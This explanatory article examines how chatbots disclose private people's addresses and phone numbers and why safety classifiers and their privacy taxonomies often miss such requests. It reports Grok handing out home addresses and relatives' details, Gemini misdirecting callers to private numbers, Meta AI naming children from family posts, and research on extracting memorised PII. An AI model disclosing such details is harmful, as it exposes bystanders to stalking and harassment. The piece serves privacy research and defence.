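# Requests for Private Personal Information and Why AI Safety Classifiers Miss Them

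## What is a targeted request for personal information, and which safeguards should catch it?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on them, and many can also search the web or read files that a user supplies. People sometimes ask chatbots about other people, such as where someone lives, how to reach them, or whether they are ill. The companies put safeguards around the model to stop harmful exchanges. A common one is the safety classifier, also called a guard model, a separate model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe. It works from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions, and a request for a stranger's address does not always fit any of those categories.

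A stranger might give a chatbot a private individual's full name and ask for that person's home address. In December 2025, journalists at the technology site Futurism tried this on Grok with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* ("doxxing" means exposing someone's private details) reported that ten queries returned a correct, current home address, seven returned a previous home address, and four returned an accurate work address. In a dozen instances, Grok gave addresses and other details for somebody else, often as a list of people with similar names. It frequently added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. Grok flatly declined only once, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests. Thirty-three names are too few to establish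 a rate for Grok, but a single refusal among them is not a borderline result.

### Personal information, PII and leakage

Personal information is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a home address, a diagnosis, a salary or a religious belief. Personally identifiable information, or PII, is narrower and covers items that single a person out, such as a phone number, an address or an identity number. The difference matters for software because a phone number has a recognisable format, unlike a sentence about somebody's depression.

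Leakage is a model's disclosure of personal information to someone who should not receive it. A targeted extraction request is one meant to obtain private information about a particular person. The Futurism queries were of this kind, though the journalists made them as a test.

The definition of leakage depends on who receives the information, so an address can leak even if it was never secret. People dispute this. Gizmodo (2026) noted that phone books once made looking up a person's contact details normal, and Harrison Dupré concedes that Grok may only be sifting databases that are already on the web and generally do not break US federal privacy law. But she argues that those databases are crowded and hard to parse, while Grok cross-referenced them with social media profiles, workplace sites and school records and gave users the result with no effort on their part. Sherman (2026) makes a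 similar point in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, arguing that a paper record in a government office takes time and travel to consult, so putting it online under a person's name changes the risk to that person even though the content stays the same. This seems right for home addresses, where both writers fear stalking and violence, but it is less obvious for an office phone number that its owner has published.

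Models also disclose personal information by accident. In *El extraño caso del hombre*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages from strangers between August and October 2026. One wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked a clinic about laser treatment, and a third was looking for a used mountain bike. In the cases he could trace, Google's Gemini Flash had usually given out his number as the contact for a business, and in one case ChatGPT had. Gizmodo mentions a software developer in Israel who had the same problem with Gemini.

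None of those callers had asked about Fernando. Their requests were innocent, so a filter would have been wrong to flag them, and only a check on the answer could have caught the error. In a targeted extraction request, by contrast, the wording gives some evidence of what the user wants. A case can also combine the two, as when Grok answered a deliberate request with a namesake's address and exposed a bystander.

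### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot can get a private person's address from four places.

- The model may have memorised it, meaning that training left the passage stored in the model so that it can reproduce it, which Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, treat as the main driver of attacks that extract training data.
- It may stand in the conversation or in documents that the operator has connected to the model, from which a retrieval program picks the passages closest to the question and passes them to the model as context.
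- A web search may bring it in, as with some of Grok's answers, where Sherman noticed that Futurism's screenshots credited home addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's data.
- The model may work it out from other clues, a process called attribute inference, which can yield a person's location, age or occupation from text that never states them.

A fix for one of these routes may not block the others. If a developer removes every address from the training data, a model with web search may still find one online. An inferred fact may not appear in any document, so there may be no record to delete.

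### The safeguards in order

A request can pass through four checks before it is answered, but few outsiders can tell how many of them a given product uses. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes layers of refusal training, system prompts (standing instructions from the operator) and filters. It adds that the filters run in only some of the places where xAI deploys the model.

The first safeguard is a classifier that checks the user's request. A typical example is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2025. It labels the text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories it violates. According to the documentation published with Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), the advantage of checking at this point is speed, because the filter can stop unsafe content before the main model generates any text. The drawback is that the classifier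 has only a name and a question to work with. From these, it cannot determine whether the name belongs to a senator or a schoolteacher, whether the user is a process server, an old friend or a violent former partner, or whether the main model has the requested address.

The request then reaches the main model, which may decline because its developer trained it to. This check has more information, since the model processes the whole conversation, the operator's instructions and any pages that a search has returned. How it responds depends on the examples in its training. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published a few weeks before the Futurism test, xAI's refusal policy centres on requests that show a clear intent to break the law, and aims to avoid over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. A bare request for an address shows no intent, which may be part of why Grok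 answered, though xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

Other developers evidently set different limits. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's" home address, and all four refused, at least at first. Sherman named nobody, so there was no address to disclose, and the replies are better evidence that the models tend to refuse such requests than of what they would do with a real name. Futurism's comparison is more informative about real names because its journalists asked about real people. Neither test can show whether a model was trained to refuse or a filter in front of it blocked the request, since the user may see much the same message in both cases.

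The next safeguard is a classifier that checks the model's answer, usually together with the request, so it can detect an actual address rather than predict whether the model will give one. Meta says this gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe request safely, because the filter blocks only unsafe replies. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta recommends using both for additional security and warns that other users' results may differ.

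The classifier that checks the answer still has no access to the facts behind the text. It could not distinguish among Grok's ten current addresses, its seven outdated ones and the addresses of namesakes. It also has no way to detect whether the person published the address on a business website that morning.

The last check is a PII detector, which finds text that looks like personal data, either by matching patterns such as the grouping of digits in a phone number or by using a trained tagger that marks names and addresses. It does not assess whether the text is harmful. A detector could have found Fernando's phone number in the message that sent a customer to him, but it would also have flagged the pharmacy's real number. An operator who deletes every number therefore loses useful answers along with harmful ones. A detector is also poor at finding personal information without a fixed form,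 such as a sentence about someone's health.

Some harmful answers contain no personal information. After refusing, Gemini and ChatGPT both told Sherman in general terms where people's addresses can be found, and Gemini named particular search services without being asked. A PII detector would find no personal data in such a reply, and a classifier that looks for private information in the answer would also pass it. Only the model's training or a rule about what the user is trying to do could stop this kind of help.

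### Measuring a classifier

Researchers test a classifier by running it on examples that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and counting how many it classifies correctly. For example, a test might contain 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 10 | 90 | 100 |
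| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 60 out of 100, or 60%. Some developers report the false-negative rate instead, which is the remainder, here 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 10 out of 100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 60 out of 70, or about 86%.
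- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.857 × 0.60) / (0.857 + 0.60), or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The classifier and the human labels agree on 150 of 200 items, or 0.75. The classifier flags 35% of all items and the labels mark 50% as harmful, so two labellers with those habits who chose at random would agree 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.50 of the time. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. Researchers also use it to check whether two people label the same examples alike.

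Precision depends heavily on the proportion of harmful items in the test, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. Suppose the same classifier handles 10,000 requests, of which only 100 are harmful. It flags 60 of those and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 86% to under 6%. A precision or F1 score from a balanced test is therefore a poor measure of how many ordinary users a filter would obstruct.

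Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English answers. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, that recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of about 77%, so Meta's test set probably contains many more harmless answers than harmful ones. Across seven other languages, recall averages 43% and the false-positive rate averages 3%. The English figures are averages that weight 13 categories of harm equally, from violent crime to election misinformation. Privacy is one of those categories, and recall for it could be much higher or lower than 69%.

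### Three ways to fail

When a chatbot gives out a stranger's address and no classifier stops it, it may be because nobody wrote a rule against it. Harrison Dupré looked for such a rule in Grok's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, and found that its list of harmful requests did not specifically include requests for personal information. xAI's terms of service did prohibit violating a person's privacy, but terms of service bind users and do not by themselves configure a filter. The omission from the card suggests that there was no privacy filter but does not prove it. The Grok 4.1 card says it filters classes "such as" bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, so an unlisted privacy filter could exist. The August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 adds safeguards for cyberattacks and again does not mention privacy among its filters.

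A classifier may also have a privacy rule that doesn't cover the request. Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category, but Meta defines it by what a response contains, and a request for someone's address doesn't contain the address. Even when a rule plainly covers a request, a classifier will miss some examples through ordinary error, such as the 40 harmful requests in the table.

It may also be that nobody tested whether the safeguards catch these requests. For Grok 4.1's input filter, xAI published false-negative rates of 3% on restricted biology and 0% on restricted chemistry, which rose to 20% and 12% when testers added prompt injection, text written to subvert the filter. It published no such rate for privacy. xAI also found that the model itself complied with 5% to 7% of several thousand requests that broke its safety policy, depending on the configuration. For Grok 4.6, it reports 0.93% on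 harmful queries across its major policy categories. Neither model card gives a separate result for requests about private people, so the overall rate could be low even if the model complies with those requests very often.

If no rule covers these requests, someone has to write one. A rule that fails to catch them needs better wording or more training examples, and an untested rule needs a test before anyone can say whether it works. Futurism found by querying Grok that it gave out addresses, but could not tell from the outside which of these fixes xAI had to make.

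## What do language models reveal when asked about a particular person?

A chatbot asked about a private individual may give a true answer, a false one, a true answer about somebody else, or a refusal. How often each happens depends on where the information comes from. Researchers have measured memorised training data most thoroughly, though mainly in small models that are now several years old. For chatbots that search the web, much of the evidence comes from journalists and from people who found a chatbot giving out their details. These cases prove that disclosure happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

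### Memorised training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. If a passage recurs often enough, the model can learn to reproduce it exactly, including any phone number in it. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the problem to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to repeat personal details word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues found that openly released models leaked more than earlier estimates suggested.

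Makhlouf and colleagues made a more careful count in 2026. They tested seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All seven were trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes about half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Because the text is public, the researchers could list the 86,689 real email addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers in it. They then ran each model on 5,000 prompts at a time and compared every address or number in the output with the list.

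The research group EleutherAI released the largest of these models, GPT-J-6B, in 2021. Given 5,000 prompts that contained almost no text and named nobody, it produced an average of 374 distinct email addresses from the list. Prompts that openly sought contact details yielded only 114. A classifier that checked the near-empty prompts would have found no request to flag.

The risk to any one person in this experiment was small. A yield of 374 is about 0.4% of the addresses on the list, and the researchers could not choose whose they got. Recovery depended most on how often an address occurred in the training data. Across all 63 runs, they recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (about one in 600) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more (about one in four). The rate for phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4% to 26%.

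An address recurs when, for example, it is part of an email signature repeated in every reply. By the same logic, a private person whose phone number appears on a single web page should face much less risk from memorisation than an estate agent whose number is on every listing. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers checked only Enron's emails.

Larger models leaked more. Four of the seven, the Pythia models, differ only in size, so they can be compared directly. On near-empty prompts, the version with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses per run, the 410-million version produced 88, and the 1.4-billion version produced 263. This trend can't safely be extended to commercial chatbots, which are far larger, because their developers may remove duplicates from the training text and also train the models to refuse some requests. Pythia and GPT-J had no such refusal training.

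### Strings that only look like personal data

A model that has seen millions of email addresses can easily make up another. In a separate test of GPT-Neo-1.3B, Makhlouf and colleagues counted an average of 1,632 distinct strings per run that were formatted like email addresses. Only 27 matched real addresses in the training data. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 matched. Counting by format alone would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold in both cases. An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues had reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers from the same model and number of prompts, without checking them against the training data in this way.

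Larger models produce more email addresses, and a higher share of them are real. On near-empty prompts, 0.3% of the email-like strings from the smallest Pythia model were real, compared with 4.1% from the largest and 7.5% from GPT-J-6B.

The verified count is a lower limit, because the Pile holds personal details from many sources and the researchers could check only those from Enron. The count may also include addresses that the model never memorised, because Enron formed many addresses from the employee's first name and surname, and a model could produce a real one by following the pattern. The researchers count these as leakage too, since the employee is exposed either way. This seems right for measuring harm to the employee, but it makes the count a less exact measure of memorisation.

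Some of the unverified strings are also harmful. A phone number the model made up may still belong to someone, and a stranger who trusts the chatbot will call it. A PII detector would flag both invented and memorised numbers.

### Why the wording of a question matters

Nazare and colleagues ran a test closer to a person looking for one particular detail. They gave seven models 16,700 English web passages that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, and counted how often each model supplied the right one. GPT-J-6B completed 15% of the email addresses, 11% of the handles and 17% of the phone numbers. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller and newer model from Meta, completed 7%, 6% and 13%.

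In one paper's English tests, phone numbers leaked most in five of the seven models, as a share of the items tested. The paper concludes that models leak handles at far higher rates than phone numbers. That holds for the raw counts, but the test set contained three times as many handles as phone numbers.

They then translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and searched the web for a sample of 200 translations per type of detail to check whether the models could have trained on them. They found no exact match. The models still leaked many of the same kinds of details. Llama 3.2 3B leaked 91% as many handles in Italian as in English, and Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaked 69% as many email addresses in Spanish. The models leaked at most 29% as many phone numbers in the other languages as in English. GPT-J-6B, which trained mostly on English, leaked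 at most 17% as many email addresses in another language and about 4% as many phone numbers.

A privacy test run only in English can miss leaks that occur in other languages. Safeguards may also be weaker in those languages. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches a smaller share of violations in other languages than in English.

Rewording reduced the leaks more than translation did. When the researchers paraphrased the passages in English, keeping the topic and general meaning, the number of leaked handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original count. Paraphrasing them in another language cut it to about a tenth of the original. The models' internal activity, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, followed a similar order. In Qwen2.5 7B, the activity for a close French, Italian or Spanish translation of an email passage had an average similarity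 of 0.68 to that for the English original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An English paraphrase scored 0.55 and a paraphrase in another language 0.42. German phone numbers, which the models also leaked far less often, did not follow this pattern.

Someone making a targeted request for a stranger's number usually knows a name and perhaps a town, but not the text that surrounded the number in the training data. The rates for original passages are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary question would extract. A detail that recurs in many different contexts may survive rewording better, but the experiment did not measure such details separately.

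### Repeated attempts through a commercial interface

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that common privacy guarantees do not measure how much training data a user can extract through an API, the interface that outside software usually uses to send text to a commercial model and receive its reply. Those guarantees concern whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. The best known is differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single record.

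Let p₀ be the probability of guessing a piece of text without the model, and p₁ the probability of getting it with the model's help. Privacy researchers often express the attacker's gain as an advantage:

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose a company forms every email address from first name and surname, so an outsider could guess an employee's address with probability 0.60, while the model produces it with probability 0.64. The model's advantage is only 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.10, even though it gives out the correct address almost two times in three. Now suppose that training raises the probability that the model produces a particular phone number a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million. An attacker would still need about a million attempts to get it. Liu and colleagues prove that a limit on one of these risks does not guarantee a limit on the other.

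They propose instead to measure how many queries an attack would need. Under their definition, a model behind an API is (l, b)-inextractable if anyone who can only query it would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of l tokens. That is 1,024 queries at b = 10 and about a million at b = 20.

A small chance of disclosure can add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt yields a person's number with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record the number as safe, but someone who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on who is asking, because a program can make far more attempts than a curious acquaintance will, and on whether the asker can recognise the right number among the wrong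 ones.

### Details in documents and images

When an operator connects a chatbot to its own files, even the fact that a document is among them can be private. If a clinic's chatbot draws on patient records, anyone who learns that a person's record is in the collection learns that the person is a patient. Makhlouf and colleagues tested how well an attacker who already has a text can tell whether it is in such a collection by checking how closely the chatbot's replies resemble it. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a text from the collection above one from outside, where 0.5 is chance. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across four collections of public questions and answers. Because the scores vary so widely and none of the collections contains personal records, they give little basis for predicting how well the attack would work on a clinic's chatbot.

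Users also supply personal information themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, filled in images of job applications, loan applications and work-permission forms with invented details, then asked models to read them out. A standing instruction told the models which phrase to use if they could not answer for privacy reasons. The four commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers asked for a detail directly, the models refused or disclosed it at these rates:

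| Model | Email address: refused / disclosed | Phone number: refused / disclosed | US Social Security number: refused / disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 65% / 25% | 30% / 70% | 95% / 5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% / 25% | 55% / 45% | 100% / 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% / 20% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 100% / 0% |

The two OpenAI models' rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that some are based on as few as 20 questions, so differences of about ten points between models mean little. The gap in rates between Social Security numbers and the other details is much larger. It appears in all four models for email addresses and in three of the four for phone numbers.

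Chen and colleagues treat every correct reading as a privacy failure. They cite Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and quote its provision on consent. But consent is only one of several legal grounds the article accepts for processing personal data, and a hiring manager who already has the form learns nothing new when a model transcribes it. Many of the refusals in the table may have been unhelpful.

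The experiment is better evidence that refusals are inconsistent. GPT-4o never disclosed a Social Security number when the researchers asked for it directly, but it disclosed 60% of the numbers when they made the same question part of a different task. This suggests that its refusals depended on the task as well as the information requested.

Openly released models varied even more. Idefics2 disclosed 84% of the email addresses and refused none, while LLaVA-1.5 refused 99% and disclosed none. The researchers also tried instructing the models to check the image for private information first. This cut LLaVA-1.6's disclosure of email addresses from 50% to zero, but Idefics2 still disclosed 86%. An operator who relies on such a safety instruction would have to test it on the particular model.

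### Facts that a model infers

Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate attribute inference with a short post that complains about traffic near an industrial area, mentions the price of tea and snacks and the time of an evening prayer, and recalls watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. Together these details suggest a Muslim living in Qatar who is now about 30. The researchers also infer that the writer is a man, because buying tea at the roadside is more common among men there. That is much weaker evidence, and a model that reasons this way will sometimes describe a real person falsely.

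In one study, ten openly released models were asked to infer a particular attribute of the writer, such as age, occupation or location, from 525 synthetic conversations. An age within five years of the true one counted as correct. Larger models generally did better within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size did not reliably predict accuracy across families. Llama-2-13B did substantially worse than several smaller models, and Gemma-4-12B did better than the larger Qwen3-14B.

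However, the researchers used Gemma-4-12B to judge free-text answers, including its own, which may explain some of its lead. The writers were also synthetic, and real people's posts may contain fewer clues or misleading ones. The experiment supports the conclusion that ordinary open models can make such inferences and that newer ones tend to make them better, but it doesn't measure how often a model would be right about a real stranger. An answer can reveal an inferred fact even if it contains no address or number and looks harmless.

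### Search, assembled profiles and wrong numbers

A chatbot with access to other people's posts can put together a profile that no single post contains. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes what happened in September to Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah. Robins had posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins had not named her, and said that none of the existing posts on the account named her either. Beneath the video on Facebook, Meta AI suggested a question about who the child was.

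Robins selected it to see what would happen, and the answer named both daughters. Meta AI then suggested asking for their ages and built a timeline from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a newborn photo that the children's grandmother had shared. It had apparently combined years of posts, most of them by relatives.

Robins is the children's mother, so the answers told her only what she already knew, and her screenshots can't show what a stranger would have seen. Even so, the case poses a problem for any safeguard that looks for bad intent in the user's request, because Meta's own software wrote the question and the user only had to select it. Each post was also harmless by itself, but a grandmother who announces a birth to her friends has not agreed to help identify the child in a video years later.

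In other cases it is hard to say where the information came from. Eileen Guo investigated several for MIT Technology Review in May 2026, and Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* is a Slovene translation of her story. The Israeli developer whom Gizmodo mentions is Daniel Abraham, 28. In March a stranger messaged him on WhatsApp for help with an account at the payment app Paybox. The stranger sent a screenshot in which Gemini gave Abraham's private number as Paybox's customer support number. Abraham does not work for Paybox, which offers no support through WhatsApp.

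Gemini's mistakes varied. When asked how to contact Paybox, it gave Abraham a third person's WhatsApp number and gave Guo the number of a separate credit card company that works with Paybox. Abraham eventually found that somebody had posted his own number on a local question-and-answer site in 2015, and it may have reached Gemini from there through training or search. Experts told Guo that personal data in the training text was the most likely cause of such errors, but that the exact mechanism was hard to establish.

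No one was trying to find Abraham, or Fernando in Pérez Colomé's article, but Guo also reports a deliberate attempt. In April, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who was experimenting with Gemini got it to reveal a colleague's private phone number. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a notice about Guo's story from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, says the story drew on continuing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. This single success shows that Gemini's safeguards can fail on a targeted request, but not how many attempts it usually takes.

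The closest thing to a count comes from DeleteMe, a company that removes people's personal data from the internet for a fee. Its chief executive, Rob Shavell, told Guo that customer enquiries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. ChatGPT accounted for 55% of the concerns, Gemini 20%, Claude 15% and other tools the rest. These shares may reflect how many people use each product, and publicity could have caused part of the rise. DeleteMe has a commercial interest in the problem, and MIT Technology Review discloses that it is a DeleteMe customer.

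Shavell describes two common kinds of complaint. In the first, a customer asks a chatbot something innocuous about themselves and gets back their real home address, phone number, relatives' names or employer. In the second, the chatbot gives plausible but false details about somebody else. An accurate answer to a customer's question about themselves suggests that other people might get it too, but doesn't prove it, because some chatbots keep information from a user's earlier conversations and may have drawn on that.

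### How often models refuse

Most of these cases involve a chatbot that answered when it should have declined, and few researchers have systematically measured refusals of privacy requests. *MLA-Trust* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as agents that could operate websites and phone apps over several steps instead of only replying in text. It used GPT-4 and keyword matching to decide whether an agent had refused. Four of the tasks required the agent to find private or sensitive information, and three of the commercial models refused at the following rates.

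| What the agent had to find | Requests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses, phone numbers, tax records and similar details, mostly of public figures | 110 | 70% | 63% | 55% |
| Health, financial and identity records in phone apps | 60 | 50% | 43% | 35% |
| Mental health, illnesses and personal experiences of public figures | 90 | 40% | 31% | 34% |
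| Sensitive facts that the request sought only indirectly | 50 | 50% | 48% | 44% |

GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate on all four tasks. The paper's main text gives refusal rates of 20% to 50% for the first two tasks, but its detailed results show 70%, so the figures in the top row may be unreliable. Openly released models generally refused less often. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, declined 20% of the questions about public figures' health and personal lives.

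A 40% refusal rate does not mean that the other 60% of responses were failures. The researchers counted refusals, not disclosures, so an agent that did not refuse may still have found nothing. Some requests also deserved an answer. Many public figures have spoken openly about their mental health, and a person who asks an agent to find a bank record on a phone may well own both. A model that refused every request would score 100% but could not help with these legitimate ones.

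GPT-4o declined 70% of requests for contact details and official records, but only 40% of those about illness and private life. Its training may have taught it to recognise familiar kinds of PII better than personal information in general, or it may have rightly treated some celebrities' health as public knowledge. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A test with private individuals would be much better at this, since very few strangers have a good reason to ask about a private person's illness.

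Working as an agent may in itself make a model less likely to refuse. In a separate comparison on other harmful requests, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 90.5% when it could only reply in text and 70.2% when it worked as an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 78.0% to 57.8%. The rates dropped as soon as the agent took its first action. If the same is true of requests for personal information, a developer who tests only the chat version of a model will overestimate how often the agent declines to look someone up.

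All 13 models date from early 2025 or before, and the commercial models Chen and colleagues tested are older. These models' refusal rates are poor estimates for the products people use at the end of 2026. The more recent evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Gemini at first declined Sherman's request for an unnamed person's address, but three months later it gave the Washington student a colleague's real number. To find out which result is typical, a developer would need to send a current model many requests about real, consenting people and repeat each request several times.

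## Do safety classifiers have a rule against such requests?

A safety classifier can still stop an exchange when a model answers a request it should have refused, but it is unlikely to do so reliably unless its taxonomy covers privacy. Most recent open classifiers have a privacy category, but the wording varies so much that the same request for a stranger's home address breaks one taxonomy's rule and not another's. Some rules apply to the request itself, and others only to an answer that contains the address.

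### What the taxonomies cover

Privacy is category S7 in Llama Guard 4. Meta defines it as responses that contain "sensitive, nonpublic personal information" that could put a person's physical, digital or financial security at risk. Meta words all 14 of the classifier's categories, including violent crime and weapons, as descriptions of responses.

GLiGuard, a much smaller classifier from Fastino Labs, has two privacy categories. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) defines "PII Exposure" as requesting or disclosing items such as addresses and Social Security numbers, and "Privacy Violation" as content that "facilitates surveillance, doxxing, or unauthorized data collection".

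Alibaba has released two families of classifiers with different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines its PII category as the "unauthorized sharing or disclosure" of sensitive details such as addresses, phone numbers and medical records. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a category for attempts to "elicit, expose, or misuse" PII such as home addresses, and "elicit" clearly covers asking for it.

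NVIDIA released its latest safety classifier in June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the classifier labels the user's message and the model's answer separately, and by default it uses the taxonomy of an earlier dataset. *Aegis2.0* (2025), the paper on that dataset, gives the full text of the taxonomy's privacy rule, which bars both requests for personally identifiable information (PII) and any mention of details such as a name, address or phone number.

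The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for WildGuard* lists "Private Information (Individual)" among 13 kinds of harm but does not define it. WildGuard classifies each request and answer as harmful or not, without giving a category, so an operator cannot tell whether privacy was the reason for a flag.

Some taxonomies omit privacy. Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, covers four types of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. An OpenAI moderation dataset that researchers often use as a test has eight categories, which *Aegis2.0* lists as sexual content, sexual content about minors, hate, threatening hate, violence, graphic violence, harassment and self-harm.

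The last two columns of this table show what the wording covers, which may differ from what the classifier flags in practice.

| Taxonomy | Source | Privacy category | Covers a request for an address? | Covers an answer that gives one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security | No | Yes, if the address counts as nonpublic |
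| GLiGuard | Zaratiana and colleagues | Requests for or disclosure of PII; also surveillance, doxxing and unauthorised data collection | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Unauthorised sharing or disclosure of sensitive PII | Only through a general rule about requests | Yes, if unauthorised |
| YuFeng-XGuard | *YuFeng-XGuard* | Attempts to elicit, expose or misuse PII | Yes | Yes |
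| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | *Aegis2.0* | Requests for PII, or mention of it | Yes | Yes |
| WildGuard | AI2 | "Private Information (Individual)", undefined | Unclear | Probably |
| ShieldGemma | Google | None | No | No |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | *Aegis2.0* | None | No | No |

Qwen3Guard's general rule is to identify requests that "attempt to elicit unsafe model responses". By that rule, asking for an address should be unsafe if disclosing it would be. Qwen's sample code supports this reading, since it includes PII among the labels that the classifier can give to a user's message. This rule may matter more in practice than Llama Guard's, because the smallest Qwen3Guard had 1.3 million downloads in a month on Hugging Face, where developers share models, compared with about 76,000 for Llama Guard 4. Downloads are only a rough guide to how many products use a classifier.

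### A home address under two rules

Suppose a user gives a private person's full name and asks for their home address, as Futurism's journalists did with Grok. On a literal reading, the request doesn't violate Llama Guard's S7, because it is not a response and the only personal information in it is a name. If the user also said they planned to frighten the person, the classifier could flag the message under non-violent crimes, which include threats and intimidation. Futurism's journalists gave no such motive in their queries.

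However, Meta did train Llama Guard 4 to classify requests, and the classifier does not apply its definitions literally. In Meta's sample code, the classifier is given only a question about how to make a bomb, and it labels the question unsafe under indiscriminate weapons. Meta's definition of that category also covers only responses, so the classifier must have learned to treat a request for a forbidden answer as a violation in itself.

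It is less clear that this carries over to privacy. Almost any useful answer to the question about the bomb would be dangerous. An answer to the question about the address breaks S7 only if the information is sensitive and nonpublic, and a request for a senator's office address can have the same form. The people who labelled the training data therefore had to decide whether to treat such requests as violations without seeing an answer. Meta's model card doesn't explain how they decided, and its scores don't help because they cover only the checking of answers. Training on requests probably narrows the gap in S7, but by an unknown amount.

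How an operator sets up the classifier could also affect its results. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells Llama Guard whether to judge the user's last message or the model's. To check a request, the operator must leave out the model's answer. The template can list the categories by name alone, in which case the classifier receives only the word "Privacy" for S7 and has to rely on its training for the rest.

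GLiGuard's rule is easier to apply because a request for an address is a request for PII, and Zaratiana and colleagues name addresses in the definition. "Privacy Violation" is a weaker basis for flagging the question, because the answer, rather than the question, facilitates doxxing. It would fit better if the user asked how to follow someone's movements or compile a file on them.

Most classifiers generate their verdict as text, but GLiGuard takes the category names and descriptions as input alongside the message and gives each category a score between 0 and 1. A category applies if it scores at least 0.5. By default, GLiGuard marks a message unsafe if any harm category applies, even if its separate safe-or-unsafe judgement was "safe". An address request could therefore be marked unsafe because of "PII Exposure" alone.

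This override raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, and lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with using the safe-or-unsafe judgement alone. Neither figure is specific to privacy.

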